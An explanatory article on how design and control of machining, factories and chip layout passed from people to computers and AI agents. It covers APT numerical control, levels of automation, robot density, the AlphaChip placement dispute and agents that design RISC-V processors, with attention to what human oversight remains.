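# Computers that design and manage other machines, and what remains of human oversight

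## How design and control passed from people to computers

Industrial automation is the use of machines, and since the 1950s increasingly of computers, for work that people used to do by hand. This work consists of design and control. Design means deciding what to build, such as the shape of a part, the layout of a circuit, or the text of a control program. Control means running the machines that make the product, or a whole plant, from moment to moment. Around 1950, people did nearly all the design and much of the control. Computers now do much of both, and the people who remain spend more of their time setting goals and checking results.

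### One part, from drawing to metal

In 1959 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a new programming system on television by machining a rocker arm cam. The cam is a small metal piece that pivots at its lower end while another part runs along its curved top. The transcript of the broadcast, MIT's *Automatically Programmed Tools* (1959), is detailed enough to show who did what.

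Ten years earlier, the job would have taken a designer to choose the shape, a draftsman to draw it and a machinist to cut it on a milling machine, which removes metal from a block with a rotating cutter. The machinist decided everything else, including the order of the cuts, the speed at which the metal met the cutter and when to stop, and few of those decisions were written down. The machinist moved the work with cranks and levers and judged by touch, sound and sight how the cut was going.

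By 1959 the machinist no longer made most of the decisions about how to cut a part. The designer and draftsman still specified the part, which in one example had a circular top with a four-inch radius, a pivot five inches below the highest point, corners and base rounded to half an inch, and two straight sides tangent to the curves. Then a new specialist, the part programmer, described the shape and the tool's route in APT ("automatically programmed tools"), an English-like language. The programmer specified a cutter with a half-inch radius, a feed rate of 7.5 inches a minute, and a tolerance of a hundredth of an inch for the finished curve. A typist punched these statements onto cards. An IBM 704 computer converted them into coded numbers on a punched paper tape, which controlled the milling machine.

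Some of the computer's work here had previously required human judgment. The machine could cut only straight lines, so the program had to break every curve into short chords. A chord of length *c* on a circle of radius *r* strays from the arc by roughly *c*²/(8*r*), so a tolerance of 0.01 inch allows chords of about 0.57 inch along the top of the cam but only 0.2 inch around its corners. The programmer chose the tolerance and the computer calculated the chords. The APT program also slowed the cutter wherever a heavy machine could not turn a corner fast enough to stay within tolerance. According to J. Francis Reintjes, who ran the MIT laboratory, APT reduced the programming time for one part at an aircraft plant from 200 hours to 5. The machine's operator still made only one check, reading the dials to confirm that the tool had returned exactly to its starting point.

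A shop that makes the same cam in 2026 starts from a computer model of the part. Software can identify the pockets, holes and contours in the model and propose a way to cut each of them, and a programmer then reviews, changes and approves the proposals, as *The Future of Machining*, in the trade magazine American Machinist, describes. *CAM Assist now used by over 1,000 machine shops globally*, an announcement by the vendor CloudNC, stresses that programmers keep every critical decision. *Is AI Taking Over CNC Machining?*, by CloudNC's partner Autodesk, puts the saving in programming time at up to 95%, though this is a seller's figure for the best case. Some systems also change the cutting speed during the cut, based on sensor readings of vibration or load on the cutter. According to American Machinist's *The Evolving Role of Machinists in Autonomous Manufacturing Environments*, the machinist's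 job then becomes to audit the software's work and override it when necessary.

| Task | Around 1950 | 1959, with APT | 2026, in a shop with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the shape | Designer | Designer | Designer, on a computer model |
| Working out the tool's route | Machinist | Part programmer, then computer | Software proposes, programmer approves |
| Setting the cutting speed | Machinist | Part programmer; computer slows for corners | Software, which may change it during the cut |
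| Moving the tool | Machinist | Machine | Machine |
| Checking the work | Machinist | Operator, from dials | Machinist, from simulations and sensor data |

### Doing, approving and monitoring

People play three roles in that table. The machinist of 1950 did the work, the programmer of 2026 approves a proposed route before the machine cuts anything, and the operator who reads the dials monitors a machine that is already running. Engineers say a system has a human in the loop when a person must act or approve before its decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. If that person is distracted or absent, the system carries on, whereas a system with a human in the loop would wait.

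The loop in these phrases is a feedback loop. A controller measures the result of its last action, compares it with the intended result, and acts again to reduce the difference. The simplest correction is *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*), where *r* is the wanted value, *y* is the measured value, and *K* is a fixed number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. A machinist turning a crank measures by eye and corrects by hand. *VAULT // 1958* (1958), an engineering article republished by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a British system of the 1950s that measured with light. The Manchester firm Ferranti fixed a finely ruled grating to the moving table of a milling machine. A dark band passed a photocell each time the table moved a ten-thousandth of an inch, and the signal went back to the control unit.

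Once a computer closes the feedback loop, a person can set goals and monitor the process while the computer handles moment-to-moment control. This arrangement is called supervisory control. Some processes, such as those in a refinery, run indefinitely, and the supervisor steps in when something looks wrong. A milling machine more often works job by job, carrying out an instruction, reporting the result and waiting for the next one.

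### From punched tape to AI agents

The transfer began with arithmetic. In 1947 John Parsons, whose company made helicopter rotor blades, and Frank Stulen needed accurate templates for checking the curve of a blade. They calculated the positions of the cutting tool on an IBM machine, but a worker still set each position by hand on a boring mill, according to American Precision Museum's *John T. Parsons*. In 1948 Parsons conceived a machine that would take its positions directly from cards or tape, and in 1949 he signed a contract with the US Air Force to build it, according to the chronology in IEEE Computer Society's *John T. Parsons*. MIT, at first a subcontractor, took over the project and had a working numerically controlled milling machine in 1952. Ten feet of paper tape ran the machine for an hour, according to a contemporary description reprinted in Ragan's *Punch Tape Programmable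 Metal Mill from 1952*.

After the APT demonstration, TIME's *How to Talk to a Tool* observed that tape-driven numerical control had eliminated the jobs of many machine operators but created jobs for mathematicians, who had to put the instructions into numbers. APT was in turn a way to do without the mathematicians. Each later tool also removed a layer of skilled work and created a thinner one above it.

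Machine tools could have been automated differently. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed a rival to numerical control called record-playback, in which a machine recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. The machinist would still have decided how to do the work, but would no longer have had to repeat it. According to *Social Choice in Machine Design*, a set of lecture notes on the historian David Noble, he saw the victory of numerical control as more a social choice than a technical necessity. Noble pointed out that the early programme cost the military $62 million to develop, performed poorly, and rested on ignorance of how much machinists knew but had never written down. *David Noble*, an obituary essay from the Society for the History of Technology, records that historians split sharply over the book in which he developed this argument. Even if one rejects Noble's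 explanation, record-playback shows that a machine can take over physical work without taking over its planning.

The next step in design was computer-aided design. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland's program Sketchpad, also from MIT, let an engineer draw on a screen with a light pen while the computer kept lines parallel or lengths equal. Such software took over redrawing and geometric construction, while the engineer still chose the shape. It took almost two decades to become common in industry. A collection of readings on the subject from the Government of Canada (1985) includes a survey of the systems used in Canada in 1981.

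Control of continuous processes was by then more advanced than control of machine tools. In a 1952 issue of Scientific American devoted to automatic control (*Vol 187 Issue 3*), the engineer Eugene Ayres wrote that oil refineries had the most advanced feedback control of any industry but were "not quite fully automatic". Automatic controllers held temperatures and flows at values that operators chose. Two later inventions shifted more of the work to controllers. The programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives machines in a repeating cycle, began to reach American car plants in 1969. It replaced cabinets of electrical relays, so changing the sequence of a production line no longer required hours of rewiring. In 1975, Honeywell and Yokogawa brought out distributed control systems (DCS), networks of controllers and operator screens that run a whole plant.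 These systems replaced long walls of dials and let a few operators at screens oversee equipment that had once needed people at many separate panels.

Until the late 1980s, engineers designed digital circuits by combining individual logic gates. Then commercial synthesis programs, the best known of which came from the American company Synopsys, began choosing the gates automatically, based on an engineer's written description of what the circuit should do in each clock cycle.

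A person had to start each of these tools and decide what to do with its output. An AI agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps by using software tools and reacting to their results, takes over that work as well. Agents already write and test circuit descriptions for chips, but in machining they are still mostly a prospect. American Machinist describes an agent that would receive a part design, choose the tooling, generate and simulate the cuts, and produce a complete program for human review, but it offers no measurements of an agent that does this. If such an agent worked as described, the only human role in that part of the job would be to approve the program at the end.

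### Levels of automation

The 1952 mill and its present-day descendant both move without an operator's hand but leave very different amounts of thinking to people, so calling a machine "automatic" is not very informative. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, researchers on how people work with machines, offered a finer description that divided any task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree.

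For the decision function they used a ten-step scale that Sheridan developed with William Verplank in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and by level 10 it acts and ignores the person entirely. The boundary between a human in the loop and a human on the loop runs between levels 5 and 6, because from level 6 the computer no longer needs the person's approval to act.

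A modern milling machine with adaptive control shows why it is better to rate four functions separately than to give the whole machine one level. Sensors automatically measure vibration, heat and cutter load, software analyzes the readings by comparing them with a simulation of the machine, and motors move the parts. These three functions are near the top of the scale, but the decision function has no single level. The choice of tool route is at level 5 if a programmer has to approve it before release. The small speed changes during the cut are at level 7 or above, because they are over before anyone could consider them. The same machinist is therefore in the loop for one decision and on the loop for the other. The MIT mill of 1952 measured its own position and moved its own table, but its decision function was at level 1 because the tape held only choices that people had already made.

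The scheme describes machines better than it predicts how people will perform with them. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may fail to describe what operators do, which leaves a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks towards the problems that designers of real control rooms face.

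### Robots, operators and dark factories

The most widely quoted measure of factory automation is robot density, the number of working industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives the newest figures. It puts the world average for 2025 at 152 and presents this as a new peak, but the two preceding annual reports give reason to doubt that claim.

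| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 162 | 132 | 152 |
| South Korea | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 |
| Singapore | 770 | 818 | 873 |
| Germany | 429 | 449 | 469 |
| United States | 295 | 307 | 323 |
| China | 470 | 166 | 193 |

China's reported robot density fell from 470 to 166 per 10,000 factory workers because the International Federation of Robotics switched to updated Chinese employment statistics. The federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) gave the higher figure, and the switch came a year later. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, which implies about 43 million factory workers at the old density and some 120 million at the new one. The revision moved China from third in the world to 22nd and lowered the world average. South Korea's drop in 2025 may have a similar cause, since its factories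 were still installing robots by the tens of thousands. Growth within one consistent series is more trustworthy than comparison across reports. On the revised basis, China's density rose by 147% between 2020 and 2025, against about 35% in the European Union and 24% in North America, according to *Roboterdichte*, the German edition of the federation's newest release.

More than 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to International Federation of Robotics data reported in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak (*Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*). Factories installed over 600,000 that year, almost six in ten of them in China. About 59% of the new robots were installed to handle materials and tend other machines, the loading and unloading that machine operators used to do.

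Even a perfect count of robots would miss much automation. These statistics don't count numerically controlled milling machines, PLCs or refinery control systems as industrial robots, so a refinery that computers run almost entirely can register close to zero. The number of feedback loops or machines that each operator supervises would be a more direct measure of control, but there seems to be no yearly international count of that, only individual cases. At the Philips shaver factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands, nine people work with 128 robots, about 14 each, according to a second-hand account in *A oscuras y sin empleados*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Gaceta.

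Factories with nobody on the production floor are called dark factories because in principle they need no lighting. Wu and Hong (2026), two reporters for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, visited one at Shenyang Machine Tool for *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting a 'dark factory'"). Driverless carts there bring workpieces to more than ten large machining centres around the clock, and robot arms clamp them in place. A workshop manager told the reporters that a worker used to tend at most two machines and load them by hand, and that production efficiency has since risen by 50%. The artificial intelligence they describe in the plant detects open flames and smoking and has little to do with cutting metal. Separate systems manage energy and lighting. At an ore-processing plant of the steel company Ansteel, the reporters found robots doing the inspection and cleaning while staff ran the whole process from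 a control centre two kilometres away.

The number of people on a factory floor can fall to zero while the number in maintenance and engineering goes up, because a headcount on the floor leaves out the people who supervise the machines from elsewhere and the engineers who design the line. The Ansteel operators still work, but in a different building. The nine people at Philips audit the finished shavers, repair and calibrate the arms, and reprogram the lines for each new model. La Gaceta also reports that the robot maker Fanuc has a plant in Japan that can run unattended for 30 days at a stretch, and that the Chinese company Xiaomi has a phone factory with an assembly line free of people, which technicians and software developers supervise from outside.

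Carmakers still need people for final assembly. Analysts at the firms Gartner and Warburg Research expect the first fully automated car assembly line around 2030, according to *China steht kurz vor der Eröffnung der ersten Fabrik* on the German website Mein-MMO. The German metalworkers' union IG Metall expects many assembly workers to move into maintenance, logistics and the monitoring of AI systems.

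### Wiener's warning

If many of the remaining jobs are in monitoring, it matters a good deal whether monitoring works. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, doubted early on that it would. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the belief that a machine can do only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control.

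Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. It adjusted its strategy using the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought people could in principle understand such machines. But because a machine works faster than a person, people may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when criticism is useless.

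Wiener treated human intervention as a feedback loop, which needs measurement as well as the power to act. He compared supervisors of fast machines to patients with ataxia, who have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. Someone may have a hand on the off switch and still not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". The paper's industrial example involves machines slow enough to watch. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had set the wrong goal and got feedback too slowly to correct it.

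Wiener argued from board games and fables, without data from automated factories, so his paper is a prediction about supervision rather than proof that it fails. He also gave two conditions for any monitoring job. The person needs a way to change the machine's course and must get the relevant information early enough to use it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge added that automation also erodes the skill a person needs to use either. The adaptive milling machine meets Wiener's conditions for some faults but not others. A machinist can see the load on the cutter rise over an hour and stop the job before the tool breaks, but if a single bad correction spoils the part's surface, the machinist may not notice until the part is finished.

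## How software turns a circuit description into a chip

Engineers produce chip layouts with electronic design automation (EDA), software that turns a description of a circuit into a layout ready for manufacture and checks it along the way. A finished layout contains millions of components joined by many metres of wire, so nobody checks it by eye the way a machinist checks the surface of a finished part.

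### From code to a factory file

Suppose an engineer wants a counter that adds one at every tick of a clock and turns on a warning light when it reaches 200. The engineer writes a few lines of register-transfer level (RTL) code stating what the eight-bit count and the light should be after each tick. The code describes the circuit's behaviour, but not its gates, their positions or the wires between them. The engineer has to settle questions about behaviour at this stage, such as whether the counter stops at 200 or carries on to 255 and starts again.

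Logic synthesis comes next. The software takes the RTL, a library of the small standard cells that the factory can make, and the engineer's constraints. It produces a netlist, which lists the cells and the connections between them. The counter becomes eight flip-flops, which each store one bit between ticks, and a couple of dozen logic gates. The most important constraint is the clock period. A period of one nanosecond allows a billion counts a second but may require larger cells that draw more power. Engineers trade off power, performance and area (PPA), and they decide how much extra power a faster clock is worth.

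Placement assigns coordinates to every cell in the netlist. An engineer first fixes the outline of the area and the positions of its outside connections. The counter needs almost no other decisions, but a block of a real processor also contains macros, which are big ready-made components, such as memory arrays, that restrict where everything else can go. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers arrange macros by hand. An engineer tries an arrangement, waits up to 72 hours for the EDA tools to evaluate it, and then either moves the macros or asks the RTL designers to change their code. This cycle can continue for months.

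The software then builds a clock tree, a branching network that delivers each tick to all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment. Next, in routing, it connects the placed cells with wires on several stacked layers of metal. If too many wires have to cross one region, the engineer may have to spread the cells out or enlarge the area.

Timing analysis adds up the delays along every path in the routed layout. When the count changes, the new value must pass through the gates to the next flip-flop before the following tick. If the time allowed is 1.0 nanosecond and the signal takes 1.1, the path has a slack of −0.1 nanoseconds and the counter may miscount at that clock speed. The timing report gives the worst negative slack in the design and the total of all the shortfalls. The engineer can shorten the path, use faster cells or accept a slower clock.

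Finally, a design rule check compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires, and another program checks that the drawn wires match the netlist. Engineers review the reports, fix or formally excuse each remaining violation, and sign off on the design. The software then writes a GDSII file, which lists the shapes on every layer, and the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

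### Placement as optimisation

Placement has caused more argument than any other stage about whether AI does better than older software. Mirhoseini and colleagues point out that 1,000 clusters of cells can go onto a grid of 1,000 squares in 1,000! ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits. A program can therefore try only a tiny fraction of these layouts, and it needs a quick way to score each one.

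The usual score is half-perimeter wirelength, which Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, defines for each group of connected pins as

HPWL = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*).

The estimated wire length of a connection is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains its pins. Pins at (0,0), (3,4) and (5,1) need a rectangle 5 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 5 + 4 = 9. Moving the last pin to (3,1) narrows the rectangle to 3 and reduces the estimate to 3 + 4 = 7. But moving a pin means moving its cell, which usually has other connections that may become longer. The program adds up the estimates for all the connections and looks for a layout with a low total.

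Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse layout, because a program that accepted only improvements would get stuck at the first layout that no single move could improve, even if a much better one lay a few moves away. The program makes a random move, such as swapping two macros, and keeps it if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, the program keeps the move with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* is a number called the temperature. A move that raises the cost by 2 has a 0.61 probability of being kept at *T* = 4 but only 0.02 at *T* = 0.5. The temperature starts high and falls slowly, so the program explores widely at first and later keeps few moves that raise the cost. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets a metal's atoms settle into an orderly structure.

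Annealing was the dominant method until the mid-1990s, according to Markov, and still works well on layouts of up to about 100,000 movable parts. For larger layouts, programs such as RePlAce, from the University of California San Diego (UCSD), move all the cells at once, treating them as electric charges that push each other apart.

### Google's learned placement

In 2020 Mirhoseini and colleagues at Google introduced a method based on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. They wanted to use it for the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own chip for AI. Their program places macros on a grid one at a time, starting with the largest. At each step a neural network takes in the netlist, the partial layout and the next macro, and gives a probability for every grid square. The program rules out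 squares that are already too full and picks one of the others at random, weighted by these probabilities.

Once all the macros are down, a quick calculation that treats wires as springs places the standard cells in clusters. Only then does the program compute a score:

*R* = −wirelength − *λ* × congestion − *γ* × density.

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is in the busiest tenth of the grid. The team set both *λ* and *γ* to 0.01. The score is a proxy for the timing, power and area that engineers care about. It is needed because training requires tens of thousands of scored layouts, and a full evaluation of each with EDA tools would be far too slow.

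The method's main promised advantage over annealing is that it learns from earlier blocks. Annealing starts from scratch on every block, whereas Google trained its network on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours and then adjusted it to each new block for up to six hours. The paper claimed layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics", but its results for five new blocks were more mixed. The network's layouts had a smaller worst timing violation than the engineers' layouts on all five blocks, but shorter wires on only three and a smaller total timing violation on only two. Annealing produced on average 14.4% more wire and 24.1% more congestion than the network, even with more computing time.

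Google used the method for a TPU that went to manufacture. Software placed the macros and cells without manual work, and an outside company then built the clock tree and did the detailed routing.

### The dispute

Specialists doubted the comparisons from early on. A second team inside Google wrote a paper in which an improved version of annealing did better than the learned method. Google refused to publish it, saying that the experiments did not support the conclusions. The company also fired a researcher who had alleged fraud, and the researcher sued. According to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), a Google investigator said in a court declaration that the researcher had admitted having no evidence for the suspicion.

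In the first outside replication, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues reverse-engineered the parts of Google's released code that Google had supplied only in compiled form, then ran the code on public processor designs (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, 2023). Annealing and Cadence's commercial placement tool both gave better results than Google's code.

Markov combined this replication with the unpublished Google paper and concluded that the original method had not improved on existing tools. He argued that Google compared its method with a weak version of annealing and ran RePlAce on clustered netlists, which RePlAce was not built for. Google also kept its TPU blocks secret, so nobody outside the company could repeat the main experiment. Markov doubted the claimed timing improvements on five blocks because the score contains no timing term. Another complaint was that Google's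 code grouped cells using initial positions from a commercial tool, which the paper had not disclosed. In the UCSD tests, these positions improved key results by 7–10%.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the replication had not tested their method because it left out the training on earlier blocks, used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and stopped training too soon. Its test chips also used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's were below 7. The lack of training on earlier blocks was the most serious objection, because on an open processor called Ariane, a network without it had needed 48 hours to approach the result that a network with it reached in 6. They also removed the initial positions in a test on a TPU block and found that this did not harm the results.

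Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had co-written the unpublished Google paper without saying so in the critique, as Goldie and colleagues point out. Andrew Kahng, the senior author of the replication, had helped create RePlAce. Goldie and Mirhoseini were defending their own invention and have since founded a chip-design company. Nature, which had published the original paper, attached a warning to it in September 2023 and reviewed it again. A year later the journal removed the warning and published an addendum by the paper's authors. Goldie and colleagues regard this as full vindication, while Markov says the addendum left the major concerns unanswered.

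Cheng and colleagues at UCSD then addressed most of the technical objections by experiment in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They used the trained network that Google had released in 2024 under the name AlphaChip. They raised the number of experience-gathering processes to 256, doubled the recommended training time, and added designs for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. The table gives their results for two of these designs, the small Ariane and the larger four-core BlackParrot. Lower is better in every column.

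| Method | Ariane: wire (m) | Ariane: total timing violation (ns) | BlackParrot: wire (m) | BlackParrot: total timing violation (ns) | BlackParrot: time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, with Google's training | 1.01 | 105 | 8.88 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 | 141 | 7.27 | 425 | 10 |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.84 | 146 | 6.10 | 240 | 0.7 |
| Human expert | 1.18 | 82 | 6.52 | 357 | under 12 |

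AlphaChip did reasonably well on Ariane's timing but badly on BlackParrot. Across nine combinations of design and process, annealing gave shorter wires than AlphaChip in seven, though AlphaChip had the smaller total timing violation in more than half. The commercial tool had the shortest wires in eight.

The new experiments also help settle some side arguments. Earlier training saved no time on Ariane, but a design with 532 macros got a usable layout only with it. Even with that training, annealing produced a layout with 12% less wire in about a twentieth of the time. Removing the initial positions no longer made the layouts worse, which supports Google on that point. Markov's complaint about the score looks stronger than before. The score's correlation with final wire length was 0.40, and with the worst timing violation only 0.05, where 1 means that two rankings agree completely and 0 that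 they are unrelated. On BlackParrot, the human expert's layout scored worse than AlphaChip's but used 27% less wire.

This is good evidence that the released version of AlphaChip is worse than well-run conventional tools on public designs. It is weaker evidence about Google's own chips, because the UCSD team had neither the TPU blocks nor Google's training data.

Google has kept using the method. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in the later Trillium and 7 in the Axion processor, and the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips. On the v5e, AlphaChip's layouts used 3.2% less wire than those of human experts, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. But both companies use it for a limited set of blocks, and people still do most of the design work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip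 AI-assisted chip design technology*. Markov suggests that Google may be using an inferior tool on unimportant blocks simply because it is Google's own. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that it took a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust. Repeated use shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not whether another tool would have done better on the same blocks.

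### Judging a tool from outside

In May 2020 Google ran nearly the right test, comparing layouts from its learned method with those of two leading commercial tools on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. The learned method beat one tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

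These results are hard to reconcile with UCSD's. TPU blocks may suit the learned method better than public designs do, or the commercial tools may have had poor settings in one of the studies. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Google has not released the blocks and the vendors' licences forbid publishing the comparison. Google did not provide results on public benchmarks when a reporter for Communications of the ACM asked for them. Patrick Madden, a placement specialist, told the same magazine that every company has a "secret sauce" and that public benchmarks exist for this reason. They let a company show how well its method works without revealing the method.

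When a network's training data is secret, outsiders also can't tell whether it may have done well on a test design because that design was in its training set. Markov raised this possibility about AlphaChip. Such an overlap would have improved AlphaChip's results in the UCSD tests, so it cannot explain why they were poor, but it could matter a great deal when a tool outperforms its rivals. A company choosing a tool can avoid much of this problem by running the candidates on its own unpublished blocks, with equal effort on each tool, and comparing the layouts after routing.

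Chip companies can buy AI design-space optimisers from the large EDA vendors, such as Synopsys's DSO.ai and Cadence's Cerebrus. These products adjust the settings of the layout algorithms without changing the algorithms themselves. Twenty settings with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, and a single run can take hours or days. One common technique, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the completed runs, uses it to predict the result and its uncertainty for untried settings, and runs the most promising next. Engineers still choose the goals, the settings that may vary and the computing budget. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore classes this kind of tuning as assistance, with a person still in charge of the overall flow. Most published figures for the gains should be treated with caution, because they come from the vendors,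 whose customers rarely release the designs behind them.

### Why nobody reads the layout

The largest design in the UCSD tests has more than 2.5 million standard cells, and its 45-nanometre version has over 100 metres of wire. An engineer who spent one second on each cell would need 29 days of continuous work and would learn very little, because a good position for one cell depends on where thousands of others are. So engineers read reports, and look at the layout only where a report shows a problem.

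Engineers trusted layouts that nobody could fully explain long before language-model agents began to operate the tools. Annealing produces a layout through a long series of partly random moves, and nobody can give a reason for the position of a particular gate. Engineers trusted the result because other programs tested it. Timing analysis and design rule checks work the same way whether a person, an annealer or a neural network placed the cells, and equivalence checking can prove that the gates still do what the RTL describes. The dispute over AlphaChip was about whether its layouts were better than others, and a mediocre layout can still pass all these checks.

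The UCSD team's annealing program also has the advantage of being repeatable. It gives exactly the same layout whenever it starts from the same random seed, so an engineer can reproduce a fault and trace it. AlphaChip's training, by contrast, sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the same machine with identical settings.

The checks are reliable only if engineers write the correct constraints. If an engineer sets the counter's clock period to two nanoseconds in the timing software, but the finished product runs it at one nanosecond, the counter may miscount even if it passed every check.

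## How AI agents design chips

After each run of an EDA tool, an engineer reads the reports, decides what to change, edits the RTL or the settings, and runs the tool again. Researchers have begun handing these steps to AI agents too. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 such systems: 1 from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

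### The agent's cycle

In an AI agent, a language model writes a command, such as one to edit a file or start a simulator. A program runs the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command.

To design the counter with the warning light, the agent reads the specification and proposes an architecture, in this case a register for the count, an adder and a comparator. It then writes the RTL and a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. If the simulation shows that the light came on one tick late, the agent checks the signals recorded around that tick. It may find, for example, that the comparator received the previous count, in which case it edits that line and runs the tests again. Once the tests pass, the agent runs synthesis, placement and routing. If the timing report shows a path that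 is too slow, the agent changes the RTL and repeats the earlier tests in case the change broke something. The cycle ends when the design passes every test and meets every target, or when the budget runs out.

An agent can repeat this cycle hundreds of times without human help, as long as each step ends in a check with a definite result. But if the specification leaves out whether the counter stops at 200 or keeps counting, the agent has to guess, and the tests it writes will probably contain the same guess.

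### A processor from 219 words

Design Conductor, an agent built by the company Verkor, produced finished layouts for several versions of a processor within 12 hours of receiving a 219-word requirements document (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, *Design Conductor*, 2026). The document called for a small processor with the RISC-V instruction set, an open standard for the basic commands a processor carries out. It specified the connections to memory, a five-stage pipeline, an average of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction, a target clock rate of 1.6 GHz, and the highest possible score on CoreMark, a common speed test for small processors. It also named the tools, including the open-source layout software OpenROAD and a reference simulator called Spike, which works out what any RISC-V program should do.

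The agent first wrote a design proposal. A second copy of the agent reviewed the multiplier by tracing seven scenarios through it cycle by cycle, and approved it but raised two major and three minor concerns. The agent then wrote the modules one at a time, each with its own testbench. Finally, it ran whole programs on the simulated processor and compared every result with Spike's.

One of these comparisons exposed a fault in how the processor handled jumps. A pipelined processor works on several instructions at once, like an assembly line, so by the time it carries out a jump, it has already fetched the instructions that come next in memory. It must discard, or "flush", these instructions before they take effect. In the test program, an instruction at address 0x2008 jumped to 0x2020, so the instructions at 0x200c and 0x2010 should never have run.

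Spike's list showed that write number 3 to the processor's registers, its small internal stores, should have put the value 0x3224 into register x2. The processor put 0x300c into register x5 instead. The agent converted the simulator's recording of 403 signals into a table and wrote a short Python script to search it. The signal that indicates a jump was correct, but one step later the instruction at 0x200c was still in the pipeline, and it went on to write the wrong value to x5. The agent concluded that the flush logic, which should have discarded that instruction, was broken. It changed the code and ran the test again. The agent could find the fault without suspecting the flush logic in advance because Spike's list gave the correct result and the first mismatch came soon after the fault. A fault that none of the test programs triggered would have stayed in the design.

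Once the tests passed, the agent worked on making the processor faster. It took some versions through to layout to find out whether a jump had to lose one cycle or two, and found that one was enough. The best version reached 1.48 GHz, 7.5% short of the target, and scored 3,261 on CoreMark, about the same as a low-power Intel Celeron from around 2010. Without its memory caches, it would fit in a square 53 micrometres on a side.

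Nobody can manufacture this layout as it stands. The agent used ASAP7, an academic process kit whose cells and design rules imitate a 7-nanometre factory process but don't belong to any factory. Real factory rules would change the clock rate, and the company would still have to manufacture and test the chip.

The result does not depend on unusual resources. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes four runs by an independent researcher with one workstation and publicly available Claude models. Together, the runs took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The processor was simpler than Verkor's, with no multiplier, and reached 1.55 GHz in the same academic kit. In each run it passed all 40 standard tests, both as RTL and as the final network of gates. In ten earlier runs, Hsu counted an average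 of 2.8 RTL bugs per run. The cycle removes the bugs that the tests can detect, and every one of those runs ended in a layout without design rule violations.

### What experts must still supply

Krishna and colleagues believe that experienced architects will remain essential, and they point to weaknesses in their own agent's work. The agent's early designs often had slow forwarding, the shortcut that passes a result straight to the next instruction, and it fixed this only after seeing the timing report. Once, when the design missed its clock target, the agent began a major rebuild of the pipeline without first looking for a simpler cause. It also reasoned about RTL as if its lines ran in sequence, like software, and in one case concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would make a faster circuit.

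The agent eventually corrected these errors using timing reports, but this took extra time and tokens. No report could make up for a missing requirement. When the document left out the limit of 1.5 cycles per instruction, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was much slower at jumps and forwarding. Given the limit, it added a cycle counter to its tests and met the target. Someone therefore had to know that the limit mattered and write it in a form that a program could measure.

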